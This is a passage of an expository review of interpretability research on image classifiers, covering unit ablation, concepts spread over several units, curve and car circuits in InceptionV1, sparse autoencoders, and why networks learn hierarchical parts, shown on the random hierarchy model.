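In the experiment, each unit in the rotated layer was a random mixture of all 256 original units. The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors than the original, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. So the original units match concepts much better than random directions do. But random directions still matched a fifth as many concepts, which suggests that some matches are easy to get with 1,197 concepts to choose from.

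The rotation does not destroy any information. If Q is the rotation, then

(Qw)·(Qa) = w·a

so a linear probe with rotated weights gives exactly the same answers as before. The rest of the network can adjust too. Zhou and colleagues' journal version of the study reports what happened when they retrained only the layers after the rotation: accuracy was 51.7 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent when they retrained the same layers without rotating anything.

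A network can therefore recognise scenes just as well without units that match objects. Bau and colleagues saw something similar when they added batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training. It made the network slightly more accurate but greatly reduced the number of concepts that matched a unit. A traffic-sign network could likewise represent octagons well without having an octagon unit.

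### Removing the units

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) tested whether units that respond to objects help a network recognise scenes. The study used AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. It set one unit's weights and constant to zero, so that the unit contributed nothing to the answer, and measured accuracy on new pictures. Removing the unit that responds to beds barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

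Other researchers had looked only at overall accuracy and concluded that units tuned to particular classes were not especially important. Zhou and colleagues reproduced that result, but an average over 365 classes hides large drops in accuracy on a few of them. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

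They also removed several units together, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. Removing ten units this way lowered accuracy for the class by more than 40 percentage points on average. Removing units at random made almost no difference, so the drop depended on which units were removed.

Bau and colleagues did the same with VGG-16 in 2020 and checked more carefully what the units detect. One of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer matches aeroplanes. The training data has classes such as "airfield" and "hangar", but no label for aeroplanes, and pictures of airfields do not always contain aeroplanes. The unit's IoU is only 0.09. Yet on pictures from ImageNet, which the network was not trained on, a threshold on the unit's activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

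For each class, they then ranked the units by how much the class suffered when they removed one unit at a time. The four that mattered most for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how well the network told ski resorts from other scenes after they removed whole groups of units, and how well it named all 365 classes:

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not | Naming all scenes |
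|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Twenty of the 512 units thus carried nearly everything the network needed to recognise ski resorts, and removing them hardly affected the other classes. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on the training pictures and measured the loss of accuracy on separate ones, so the ranking could not just reflect chance features of the test pictures. The pattern also held for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0 per cent, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

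The classifier therefore uses these units, but it is slightly less certain that it uses the concepts they are named after. Setting the snow unit to zero also removes its response to other things, such as white walls. Still, the names are unlikely to be badly wrong, because they fit the results of both experiments. Removing the bed unit made the classifier worse at recognising bedrooms and youth hostels, and the units it relied on to recognise ski resorts included ones for snow and mountains.

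Attacks on the network affect the same units. Bau and colleagues altered a picture of a ski resort, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and those for beds, heads and sofas became more active in parts of the picture that contained none of these things. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and the false one. A detector that works on ordinary pictures can therefore fail on a picture designed to fool the classifier.

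### Concepts spread over several units

A layer with 256 units can't have a separate unit for each of 1,197 concepts. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) therefore asked how much better a combination of units would match a concept than the best single unit. They mostly tested an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using pictures from the Broden dataset.

Their method keeps Network Dissection's threshold for each unit but adds a weight. At each position in the picture, mₖ is 1 if unit k exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise. The combination marks the position as part of a dog, say, if

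w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ > 0.

Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights from labelled pictures, so this is a linear probe on simplified activations. They also trained ordinary linear probes on each unit's average activation to say whether a picture contained the concept at all. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit on new pictures:

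| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking where the concept is | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Saying whether it is present | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

These percentages are less impressive than they look. A combination can always copy the best single unit by setting the other weights to zero, so it should lose only when training goes wrong. Fong and Vedaldi found that this is what happened. Most of the concepts for which the combination lost had very few example pictures or covered about 1 per cent of the picture. In the last layer, 103 of the 133 such concepts on the second task had no more than 20 positive examples. The decline in the first row may therefore reflect the coarser grid of later layers, which makes small objects hard to mark, rather than a closer match between single units and concepts.

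The size of the improvement is better evidence that concepts are spread across units. Even for colours, combinations of units did up to four times as well as single units. When Fong and Vedaldi combined units from the last layer to mark where a concept was, the results stopped improving at about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Later researchers have used the 16-unit version, and *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses it as a baseline.

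A single unit can also respond to several concepts. One unit in the last layer matches horses, sheep and cows about equally well, with IoUs of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.20. It seems to detect the torso of a grazing animal, a sensible concept that isn't in the Broden list. Fong and Vedaldi report in the *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’* that another unit matches swimming pools, aquariums and pool tables. One first-layer unit is also the best match in its layer for all three, so they may simply share a blue or green colour.

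In the unit that best matches "train" in this layer, 26 pictures without trains produce stronger activation than any picture with one. A researcher who looked only at the top few pictures would not call it a train unit.

This is consistent with the rotation test. Single units match concepts much better than random directions do, and directions chosen using labels match them better still. Fong and Vedaldi found that, for 82 per cent of concepts in the last layer, how well each unit matched the concept on its own correlated significantly with its weight in the combination. So a combination usually gives the most weight to the units that Network Dissection would identify.

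They found that combinations of units did five to six times as well as single units in networks trained without human labels, compared with two to four times in networks trained on labels. Comparing training tasks by counting object units therefore underestimates what the unlabelled networks represent. More recent work tends to allow for this. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), for example, treats single neurons, channels and combinations of neurons all as things that can be explained.

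### Concepts by depth in vision transformers

A unit in the first layer of a convolutional network receives input from only a few pixels, so it can detect a colour or an edge but not a bed. This limit is one reason convolutional networks detect colours in earlier layers than objects. A vision transformer can combine information from the whole picture in its first layer. If it still detects simple concepts before objects, the limit cannot be the whole explanation.

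In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) studied four 12-layer vision transformers. They labelled the units with CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP scores how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each of 113,305 pictures, and each unit gets the word that best fits the pictures that activate it most. The researchers kept only units whose match was better than their layer's average, a little over 300 of the 768 in each layer.

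Colours were the largest category in the first layer of all four networks and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the later ones. The early layers had fewer than 100 different concepts, and the late ones about twice as many. Many early units detected the same concept. In one network, 19 units in the first layer were named "green".

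So the order that Zhou and colleagues saw in AlexNet also appears in networks without small windows. It may arise because objects are more complicated to detect than colours and so take more layers. The evidence is weaker than for the scene networks in one respect, because the names depend on CLIP's scores for whole pictures instead of labels on individual pixels.

The same results revise the earlier account of learning without labels. Only one of the four transformers was trained on class labels. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures, yet a very high share of the units in its late layers were named after animals, plants and other natural things. The masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in missing parts of a picture, was more like the older networks trained without labels and had more units for textures and materials. The training task seems to matter more than whether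 it involves human labels, although these networks also differ in how much data they were trained on.

Dorszewski and colleagues also trained some of the networks further on narrower tasks, telling 200 species of bird apart or sorting blood cells into 8 types. The networks generally ended up with fewer different concepts, and those that remained shifted towards the new task, much as AlexNet's units changed when its training moved from ImageNet to scenes.

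Combinations of units also follow this order by depth. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) studies them in a CLIP transformer using sparse autoencoders, small models that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Directions in early layers responded to repeating patterns and textures, such as mesh or folded cloth, and those in later layers responded to coherent objects and scenes. The autoencoders learned these directions from the transformer's response to random noise, so the order does not depend on the researchers' choice of photographs.

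Simple properties can become harder to read from a network's last layers. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) trained probes on a vision transformer to find the boundaries between things and estimate how far away they were. Boundaries were easiest to read at layer 5, with a score of 0.833, and distance at layer 8. Towards the output, the boundary score fell to 0.617 and the error in distance rose by 13 per cent. A probe on the last layer alone could therefore miss much of what the network had computed earlier.

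In that study, removing the direction that the distance probe had found raised the error in distance by 49 to 165 per cent, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 1 per cent. The information about distance is therefore concentrated in that direction. But the test measured only how well distance could still be read from the network, not whether the network still classified pictures correctly. Unlike the ski-resort experiment, it therefore doesn't show that the network uses this information.

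## How one ImageNet classifier builds objects from curves and colours

How a network gets from colours and textures to objects depends on the weights between its units. Researchers have studied these weights most closely in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) first worked out what individual units respond to, then examined the weights that connect them to units in the previous layer. They call a group of connected units a circuit.

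### From edges to curves

InceptionV1's first five layers have 1,056 units. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts them into families, such as units that detect the same line at different angles. It warns that many of these families are just convenient groupings.

The first layer consists mostly of units for edges and for contrasts between colours. An edge unit has positive weights on one side of a small patch and negative weights on the other, so it might respond to light on the left and dark on the right, but not to the reverse. The layer usually also has a unit with the opposite signs. If the first unit's weighted sum is s, the two units produce max(0, s) and max(0, −s), and a unit in the second layer can add them:

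max(0, s) + max(0, −s) = |s|

An edge with s = 3 and its reverse, with s = −3, both give 3, so the second-layer unit detects the edge whichever side is darker.

About a quarter of the units in the third layer detect lines. Others detect corners or tiny curves, which they assemble from short pieces of edge, and one detects a very small circle. Units in the fourth layer detect larger curves, triangles and small circles. The fifth layer has units that detect spirals, object boundaries and curves with a radius of about 60 pixels.

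A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early curve unit in the fourth layer to each of these larger curve units. Each weight sets how strongly the early unit's activity at that position raises or lowers the later unit's activation. When the two units detect curves of similar orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The later unit therefore detects a larger curve by adding up activity from short curves along its length. When the early unit detects the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

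Olah and colleagues simplified this wiring slightly. The network computes the step in two parts and sets negative values to zero in between, but they ignored this and multiplied the two sets of weights together. They also don't understand the role of many smaller weights. Still, random weights are unlikely to line up along a curve, so the wiring is better evidence that training produced the concept than a probe's score without a comparison with an untrained network.

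### Testing the curve units

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ten units in the fifth layer detect curves. The large contributions to the activation of one of them, unit 379, came from curves, although it could have been a clock detector, since many of the pictures that activate it most strongly show clocks. These contributions can be calculated exactly because the unit's activation, before negative values become zero, is a weighted sum of activations in the fourth layer. Each fourth-layer activation contributes its value multiplied by its weight.

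Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. The pictures with strong activations reliably showed curves. But unit 379 is active in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata saw no curve in many of the weakly activating pictures. When the researchers weighted each case by activation strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total. They attribute the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy pictures, and their analysis of the weights revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The name "curve detector" therefore describes the unit's strong responses better than its weak ones.

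The researchers drew their own curves, varying the angle and radius, to separate the effect of curves from that of clocks and other objects. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew stronger as the researchers rounded the angles off.

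The researchers also rotated photographs that activated one of the units. As that unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit for the next angle rose, which suggests that the units detect rotated versions of the same thing. In the drawings, however, barely visible changes in angle or radius could change a unit's activation by several standard deviations, so a safety check that relied on such a unit might be easy to disrupt.

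In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of how InceptionV1 is wired to detect curves by setting the weights of a small network by hand to match it. The small network's curve units responded much like InceptionV1's to drawn curves of different angles and radii. This is good evidence that the account is right about the main steps, though drawn curves are an easier test than photographs.

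These experiments don't measure how much the classifier's accuracy depends on curves, whereas the scene-network experiments measured the effect of removing units. The evidence that the classifier uses curves is in its weights, which connect the curve units to later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes in the way one would expect.

### From wheels and windows to a car

In the sixth layer, units begin to respond to objects rather than abstract shapes. One unit responds to upward curves and to curves at two other angles. This combination makes sense because the photographs that activate the unit show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The seventh layer has units for wheels, windows and car bodies, and the eighth has a unit that detects cars.

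Olah and colleagues describe how curves make circles and how wheels and windows make a car, but they do not trace the wheel unit back to the circles. It is a natural inference that the wheel detector uses circle detectors.

The car unit has a separate grid of weights for each part. Its weights favour windows at the top of the patch it covers and wheels at the bottom. The following invented numbers, with the grid reduced to two rows, illustrate how this works:

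| Position | Weight for windows | Weight for wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Top | +2 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | +2 |

If a photograph of a car produces a window activation of 3 at the top and a wheel activation of 3 at the bottom, the car unit's sum is 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12. Turning the photograph upside down changes the sum to −3 − 3 = −6, so the unit outputs zero. With a weight of +1 everywhere, both photographs would give 6, and the unit would respond to windows and wheels in any arrangement.

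InceptionV1 often detects how an object's parts are arranged, although a jumble of the right parts might be enough to recognise many objects. For dogs, which make up over a hundred of its classes, it has separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right. Over three layers, the units for each direction inhibit those for the other. A later unit has positive weights from both, so it responds to a dog's head facing either way. The second layer combines the two kinds of edge in the same way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this arrangement for dog heads, because a unit that ignored the positions of eyes, snout and fur would have been simpler.

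*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that the circuits for different categories shared anywhere from less than 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent of their wiring.

### Colour units and the octagon

InceptionV1's early colour units mostly compare a colour with its near opposite, such as blue with yellow. From the fourth layer on, many compare a colour with the absence of colour. This layer also has units that detect black-and-white areas, and Olah and colleagues could work out how they function from the weights. Almost all the large weights into these detectors are negative and come from colour units, so a detector switches off when any of those colour units is active. The circuit roughly computes "not (colour 1 or colour 2 or ...)".

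In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk looked for colour units in VGG and AlexNet by finding those whose average activation changed significantly between colour and grey versions of pictures. They then varied the hue of a single-coloured image to see which hues activated each unit most. In MIT CSAIL's Network Dissection results for a network with 96 first-layer units, two of those units match "red", with IoUs of 0.11 and 0.09, so a network can have something like a red detector after a single layer.

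An octagon detector would need more layers. It could have positive weights for horizontal lines at the top and bottom, vertical lines at the left and right, and diagonal lines in between. InceptionV1 has line units from the third layer on, and it builds its triangle detectors from lines in a similar way.

Excluding circles would be harder. The middle of an octagon's side is only 7.6 per cent closer to the centre than its corners, a difference of less than 5 pixels on a sign with a radius of 60 pixels. Since curve units respond weakly even to angles, circle units probably respond to octagons as well. An octagon detector would therefore also need positive weights for corners or negative weights for smooth curves.

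Olah and colleagues describe corner, triangle and circle detectors in InceptionV1 but no octagon detector. An octagon detector would help little in classifying ImageNet images, because ImageNet has a class for street signs in general but none for stop signs. Even a unit that responded to octagons might serve a purpose other than detecting them. Later layers, for example, seem to use the triangle detectors mostly to detect several edges at once, or as one of many clues to an object's outline.

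An octagon detector would be more useful for classifying traffic signs than for classifying ImageNet photos, and a traffic-sign network may well have the parts to build one. Olah and colleagues found similar curve units in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and in networks trained on scenes, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Someone would have to examine a traffic-sign network's weights in the same way to find out whether the parts combine into an octagon detector.

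### Several concepts in one unit

*An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) points out that we can interpret a weight only if we know what the units at both ends detect. Many units respond to several unrelated things. One unit in a late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The images that activate it most contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it isn't detecting a subtle property that cats and cars share. If two connected units each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

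The car circuit may show how such units arise. The network has a car unit in its eighth layer, but in the ninth it spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a network represent more concepts than it has units.

For example, suppose a layer has four units and represents each concept by activating two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six concepts. If cars activate units 1 and 2, a car produces the activations (1, 1, 0, 0). The next layer can detect it by computing

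max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1),

which is 1 for the car and 0 for each of the other five concepts on its own. Every unit responds to three different concepts, yet no information is lost as long as only one concept appears at a time. If the picture also contains the concept that activates units 3 and 4, the activations are (1, 1, 1, 1), and the next layer detects all six concepts, including four that aren't there.

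The arrangement therefore suits concepts that rarely appear together, as Olah and colleagues suppose for cars and dogs.

### Filling the gaps between curve detectors

A probe could separate the six concepts in the example, but someone would need to know what they were and label pictures of each. A sparse autoencoder looks for the directions without labels. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of learned directions:

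x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f, which can't be negative, is the amount of that direction in x. There are more directions than units. Training reduces the difference between x and the sum, plus a penalty:

λ · (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction and λ sets how much the penalty matters. The autoencoder could rewrite the car's activations, (1, 1, 0, 0), as unit 1 plus unit 2, for a penalty of 2λ. A single direction (1, 1, 0, 0) has length √2, so using it costs only about 1.41λ. If cars are common enough, training should therefore find the car direction.

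In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained autoencoders on InceptionV1's first five layers, with two to eight times as many directions as units. In the fifth layer, the ten curve units leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the angles they cover. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed these gaps and thought "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different angles, helped fill them.

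Gorton's autoencoder found directions that match the known curve units and others that respond to curves at the missing angles. She tested them with the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues used. So the network does represent curves at those angles, but in combinations of units. The lack of an octagon unit in InceptionV1 is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent octagons.

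One double-curve unit separated mainly into three directions, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this last direction was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. In these, the double-curve direction responded less and the single-curve directions responded more. This fits her suspicion, but it also means that the concepts an autoencoder finds depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic count. She didn't change the new directions inside the network to see whether later layers use them.

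Sparse autoencoders have since been used to find parts of objects in a classifier that identifies types of aircraft. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further to recognise 70 families of aircraft, which it did with 92.2 per cent accuracy. Sharma then trained an autoencoder with 8,192 directions on the network's last stage. Without any labels for parts, the autoencoder learned directions for the cabin windows of airliners, for the cabin windows of business jets and for the struts between a biplane's wings.

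The separation was incomplete. One direction responded mostly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and only on the Boeing 737. As with the octagon and the stop sign, it may be detecting the class instead of the part. Sharma also blurred the parts of pictures that eight of the directions responded to and, separately, set those directions to zero. He compared the results with those from blurring random regions and zeroing random directions. He concluded that the information used for a classification is often spread over several directions and parts of the picture.

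### Tracing concepts automatically

Olah and colleagues studied their circuits one at a time, which takes too long for a whole network. Two newer methods trace concepts between layers automatically, but separately for each picture.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, build a classifier that is easier to trace. They place sparse autoencoders between its layers and pass only the autoencoders' output to the next layer, so the class scores depend entirely on the concepts the autoencoders have found. The other layers are of a kind called B-cos, in which a unit computes

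(w·x) · |cos(w, x)|ᴮ⁻¹

where the weights w have length 1 and cos(w, x) measures how closely the input x points in the same direction as w. There is no added constant. For any one picture, the cosine is just a number, so each layer amounts to a weighted sum, and so does a whole stack of them. A class score can therefore be divided exactly into contributions from the concepts in any layer.

In one example, the early concept "yellow" contributes 4.3 per cent of the score for "school bus". A later concept, "wheel", contributes to several classes. The method can also divide a later concept into contributions from earlier ones, and any concept into contributions from pixels.

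The contributions add up by construction, so in this sense they are perfectly faithful to the network, but they don't measure how the output would change if a concept were absent. Suppose a unit has B = 2 and weights (0.6, 0.8), and two concepts have activations of 3 and 4. The weighted sum is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 and the cosine is 1, so the output is 5 and the first concept contributes 1.8 of it. Removing that concept reduces the sum to 3.2 and the cosine to 0.8, so the output falls by 2.44 to 2.56, a larger drop than the concept's contribution of 1.8. Removing "yellow" could likewise change the score for "school bus" by more or less than 4.3 per cent.

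Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied the design to convolutional networks and vision transformers and report competitive accuracy on ImageNet. They also report that their contributions measure a concept's importance better than earlier approximate methods. To check that each concept is consistent, they used DINOv2 to compare the image regions that activate it, and subtracted a baseline score from a concept that responds to random regions. Their concepts were more consistent than those of earlier methods, and people found them easier to interpret. However, FaCT explains only networks built with this design, so we can't use it to find out what an existing stop-sign classifier has learned.

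The interlayer concept graph works on ordinary classifiers. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) tested their framework on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and vision transformers. For each layer, they collected 50,000 lists of activations, each from one position in one picture, and favoured positions that contributed more to the network's answer. They grouped the lists into concepts using clustering or sparse autoencoders. To label a concept, they traced its activations back to the pixels that caused them. Tracing is especially important in transformers, where the activations at one position can depend on a distant part of the picture.

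Each concept is a point in the graph, and arrows show how much it influences concepts in a later layer. Integrated Gradients worked best for measuring this influence. It gradually raises the earlier concepts from a baseline, such as zero, to their actual values and adds up the slope of the later concept along the way.

Suppose a car concept has the value max(0, window + wheel − 1), and the window and wheel activations are both 1. The car concept is then 1. The slope for each part is also 1, so multiplying slope by activation would credit each part with the whole result. If we raise both activations together from zero, the car concept stays at zero until they reach 0.5 and then rises. Integrated Gradients therefore credits each part with 0.5, and the two credits add up to the car concept's value of 1.

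To choose between methods, Kim, Han and Kwak ran insertion and deletion tests between pairs of layers. They removed the earlier concepts in order of estimated influence and recorded how quickly the later concept weakened, or added them back and recorded how quickly it recovered. A better ranking produces faster changes. Integrated Gradients was the most faithful method in these tests, but that does not prove that every arrow is right. Removing a concept can also produce activations that no real picture would, and the network's response to those may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

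They used the graph to trace the main routes that led to correct answers, mistakes and answers to pictures altered to fool the network. If a network misclassifies a stop sign, a graph like this could help locate the layer where the octagon, colour or lettering stopped influencing the answer, provided the network represents them as separate concepts.

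## Artificial data with a known hierarchy: why training finds the parts first

The weights of InceptionV1 show how a network combines windows and wheels into a car, but not why training produced those weights when neither part is labelled. This is hard to study with photographs, because nobody can list every part of a car or every way a wheel can look. Several groups have therefore trained networks on artificial data whose parts they designed. Their results suggest that when a label depends on parts, and those parts depend on smaller parts, a network that learns the parts can learn the label from far fewer examples.

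### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced one such kind of data, the random hierarchy model, in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. It produces strings of symbols that resemble pictures in two ways. First, they have levels, just as a picture may contain a face, which contains eyes and a mouth, which consist of edges. Second, every part comes in several interchangeable versions, as there are many ways to draw an eye.

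A program generates each string from its class. It replaces the class with s symbols, then replaces each of those with s simpler symbols, and so on for L rounds. The final string has d = sᴸ symbols, and the network receives only this string and the class. The class and each symbol that gets replaced have m possible replacement groups, which Cagnetta and colleagues call synonyms, and the program picks one at random each time. They draw the lists of synonyms at random, then keep them fixed, and no group may stand for two different things.

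Here is a small invented example with two classes, s = 2, L = 2 and m = 2:

| Symbol | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | AB | AC |
| Class 2 | BA | CB |
| A | pq | rr |
| B | qp | pr |
| C | qq | rp |

To generate an example of class 1, the program might choose AC, then replace A with pq and C with rp, which gives "pqrp". The hidden symbols A, B and C are like the octagon on a stop sign because they help determine the class but aren't labelled.

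### How the labels reveal the parts

One can find the hidden symbols by counting. Suppose both classes are equally common, and we look only at the second half of each string:

| Pair in the second half | Hidden symbol | Share of strings in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| pq or rr | A | 0% |
| qp or pr | B | 50% |
| qq or rp | C | 100% |

Synonyms have the same share because the class affects only which hidden symbol appears, not which version of it the program chooses. The counts therefore sort the six pairs into three groups without any group labels. Replacing each pair with its group's name shortens the string from four symbols to two and makes it much easier to classify.

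Gradient descent can do the same sorting without an explicit count. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer that receives a single pair from each string. In the first training step, a hidden unit's response to a pair μ changes in proportion to

Σ a(α) · [N(μ, α) − N(μ)/n]

where the sum runs over the n classes, a(α) is the weight from the unit to class α, N(μ, α) is the number of training strings of class α that contain the pair, and N(μ) is the number of all training strings that contain it. The change depends on the pair only through these counts.

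With 800 strings from the small example, each version of C appears about 100 times in class 1 and never in class 2. The unit's responses to qq and rp, the two versions of C, therefore both change by 50a(1) − 50a(2). Its responses to the two versions of A change by the exact opposite amount, and its responses to those of B don't change. The unit now responds alike to pairs that mean the same, whatever its weights to the classes.

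### How many examples this takes

In a real training set, the counts fluctuate by chance, so the network needs enough examples for the differences between hidden symbols to stand out. Consider a larger case with 10 classes, 10 symbols at each level, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3. Each string has eight symbols. To write one, the program makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices with eight options each, so there are

10 × 8⁷ = 20,971,520

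possible strings. In general, the number is n · m^((d−1)/(s−1)).

For a given class, three of the program's choices determine the pair at any one of the four places where a pair can stand. This makes 8³ = 512 equally likely routes to 80 possible pairs, so each pair has 6.4 routes on average. Because the rules are random, the number of routes to a pair typically deviates from this average by about √6.4, or 2.5 routes, which is 40 per cent of the average. This deviation is the signal, because it makes a pair more common in some classes than in others.

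The noise depends on the number of training strings, P. These are spread over 10 classes and 80 pairs, so each combination of class and pair appears about P/800 times, with a chance error of about the square root of that number. With 800 strings, each combination appears about once and the error is as large as the count. With 5,120 strings, each appears about 6.4 times and the error falls to 40 per cent of the count, the same size as the signal. A network should therefore start to distinguish the hidden symbols at around 5,000 examples, or one in every 4,096 possible strings.

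With v symbols at each level, signal and noise are equal when

P/(n·m·v) = mᴸ/(m·v), so P = n·mᴸ.

The number of symbols cancels out. This version of the argument treats the routes as independent, which is only approximately true, but Cagnetta and colleagues derive the same formula for large m and n through a longer calculation.

Their experiments agree with it closely. They trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers on training sets of different sizes and recorded the size of the smallest set that brought the error on new strings below a tenth of the error from guessing. This size followed n·mᴸ as they varied the numbers of classes, synonyms and levels.

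Each filter in these networks covered exactly one group of s symbols, so the design contained some information about the hierarchy. Deep networks without that advantage, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, needed about sᴸ times as many examples. In the case above, that would be about 41,000 instead of 5,120, which is still only one in 512 of the possible strings.

Networks with only one hidden layer needed far more examples than deep ones. Just to bring the error down to 70 per cent of the error from guessing, they needed a number proportional to the number of possible strings. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this only with two levels, but the gap should widen quickly with more. Adding a fourth level to the larger example raises the deep network's requirement from about 5,000 to about 41,000 examples, while the number of possible strings rises from 21 million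 to some 350 trillion.

### What the hidden layers learn

A low error alone does not prove that the network has found the hidden symbols. To check, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced every group in a string with one of its synonyms and measured how much the activations changed:

sensitivity = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

Here f(x) is the list of a layer's activations for the string x, x′ is the same string with synonyms swapped in, and y is an unrelated string. If swapping synonyms changes the activations by 2 on this measure, and the activations for two unrelated strings differ by 40, the sensitivity is 0.05. A value near 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the activations about as much as switching to an unrelated string, and a value near 0 means that it barely changes them.

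They measured this in a four-layer network trained on data with eight classes, eight symbols, eight synonyms and three levels. The formula predicts that the network needs 8 × 8³ = 4,096 training examples. At about that number, sensitivity to swaps among the lowest-level synonyms fell from high to low in the second layer and beyond. Swaps one level up stopped mattering from the third layer on, and swaps at the top level only in the fourth. In networks trained on other versions of the data, the second layer's sensitivity also fell at the training-set size the formula predicts for each.

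The first layer cannot remove the effect of the swaps because each unit only computes a weighted sum before negative values are set to zero. A unit's 16 weights would have to satisfy 56 equations to give the same sum for all eight versions of each of the eight symbols.

In this experiment, the layers therefore follow the hierarchy, with simple parts early and complex ones late, much as Zhou and colleagues found in scene classifiers. But the network needs about as many examples to learn the simple parts as the complex ones, since its sensitivity to swaps disappeared at about the same training-set size for every level.

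Networks trained on too few examples remained sensitive to the swaps, so the architecture alone does not explain the result. The error on new strings fell at the same training-set size as the sensitivity did, which suggests that the network uses the hidden symbols. However, Cagnetta and colleagues did not test this by changing activations inside the network.

### When training does not find the parts

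A network can fit its training labels without learning new features if its weights hardly move. Let θ be the starting weights and Δ the total change during training. If Δ is small enough, the output is approximately

f(x; θ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + Δ · ∇f(x; θ)

where ∇f(x; θ) lists how strongly the output responds to each weight at the start. These responses act as a fixed set of random features, and training only decides how much weight to give each one. Researchers call this lazy training. It happens in extremely wide networks with a common choice of scale for the weights, because tiny changes to a huge number of weights add up to the required output. The intermediate layers stay almost as they were before training, so a probe on them should score about the same as the untrained baseline.

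In their main experiments, Cagnetta and colleagues prevented this by scaling down the last layer as they made the network wider, so that the earlier weights had to move further. They also trained networks lazily on data with two levels. With few examples, the lazy networks did as well as the others, since even fixed features can pick up some of the correlation between pairs and classes. With more examples, their error stopped falling and stayed well above zero, even when the training set contained almost every possible string. A network can thus improve at its task for a while without forming any of the concepts behind the label.

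Ordinary image classifiers don't seem to train entirely this way. When Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet on scenes, some of its dog detectors came to detect other things, which could not have happened if the features had stayed fixed.

Networks also fail if the individual parts give no information about the class. Cagnetta and colleagues changed the rules so that every group of symbols, at every level, was equally common in all classes. The strings still had the same kind of hierarchy, and the network's filters still matched it. Yet even after training on over 90 per cent of all possible strings, the error stayed close to that of guessing, particularly when there were more than two symbols. So a hierarchy is not enough for a network to find the parts unless each part, on its own, also makes some classes more likely than others.

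### Staircases

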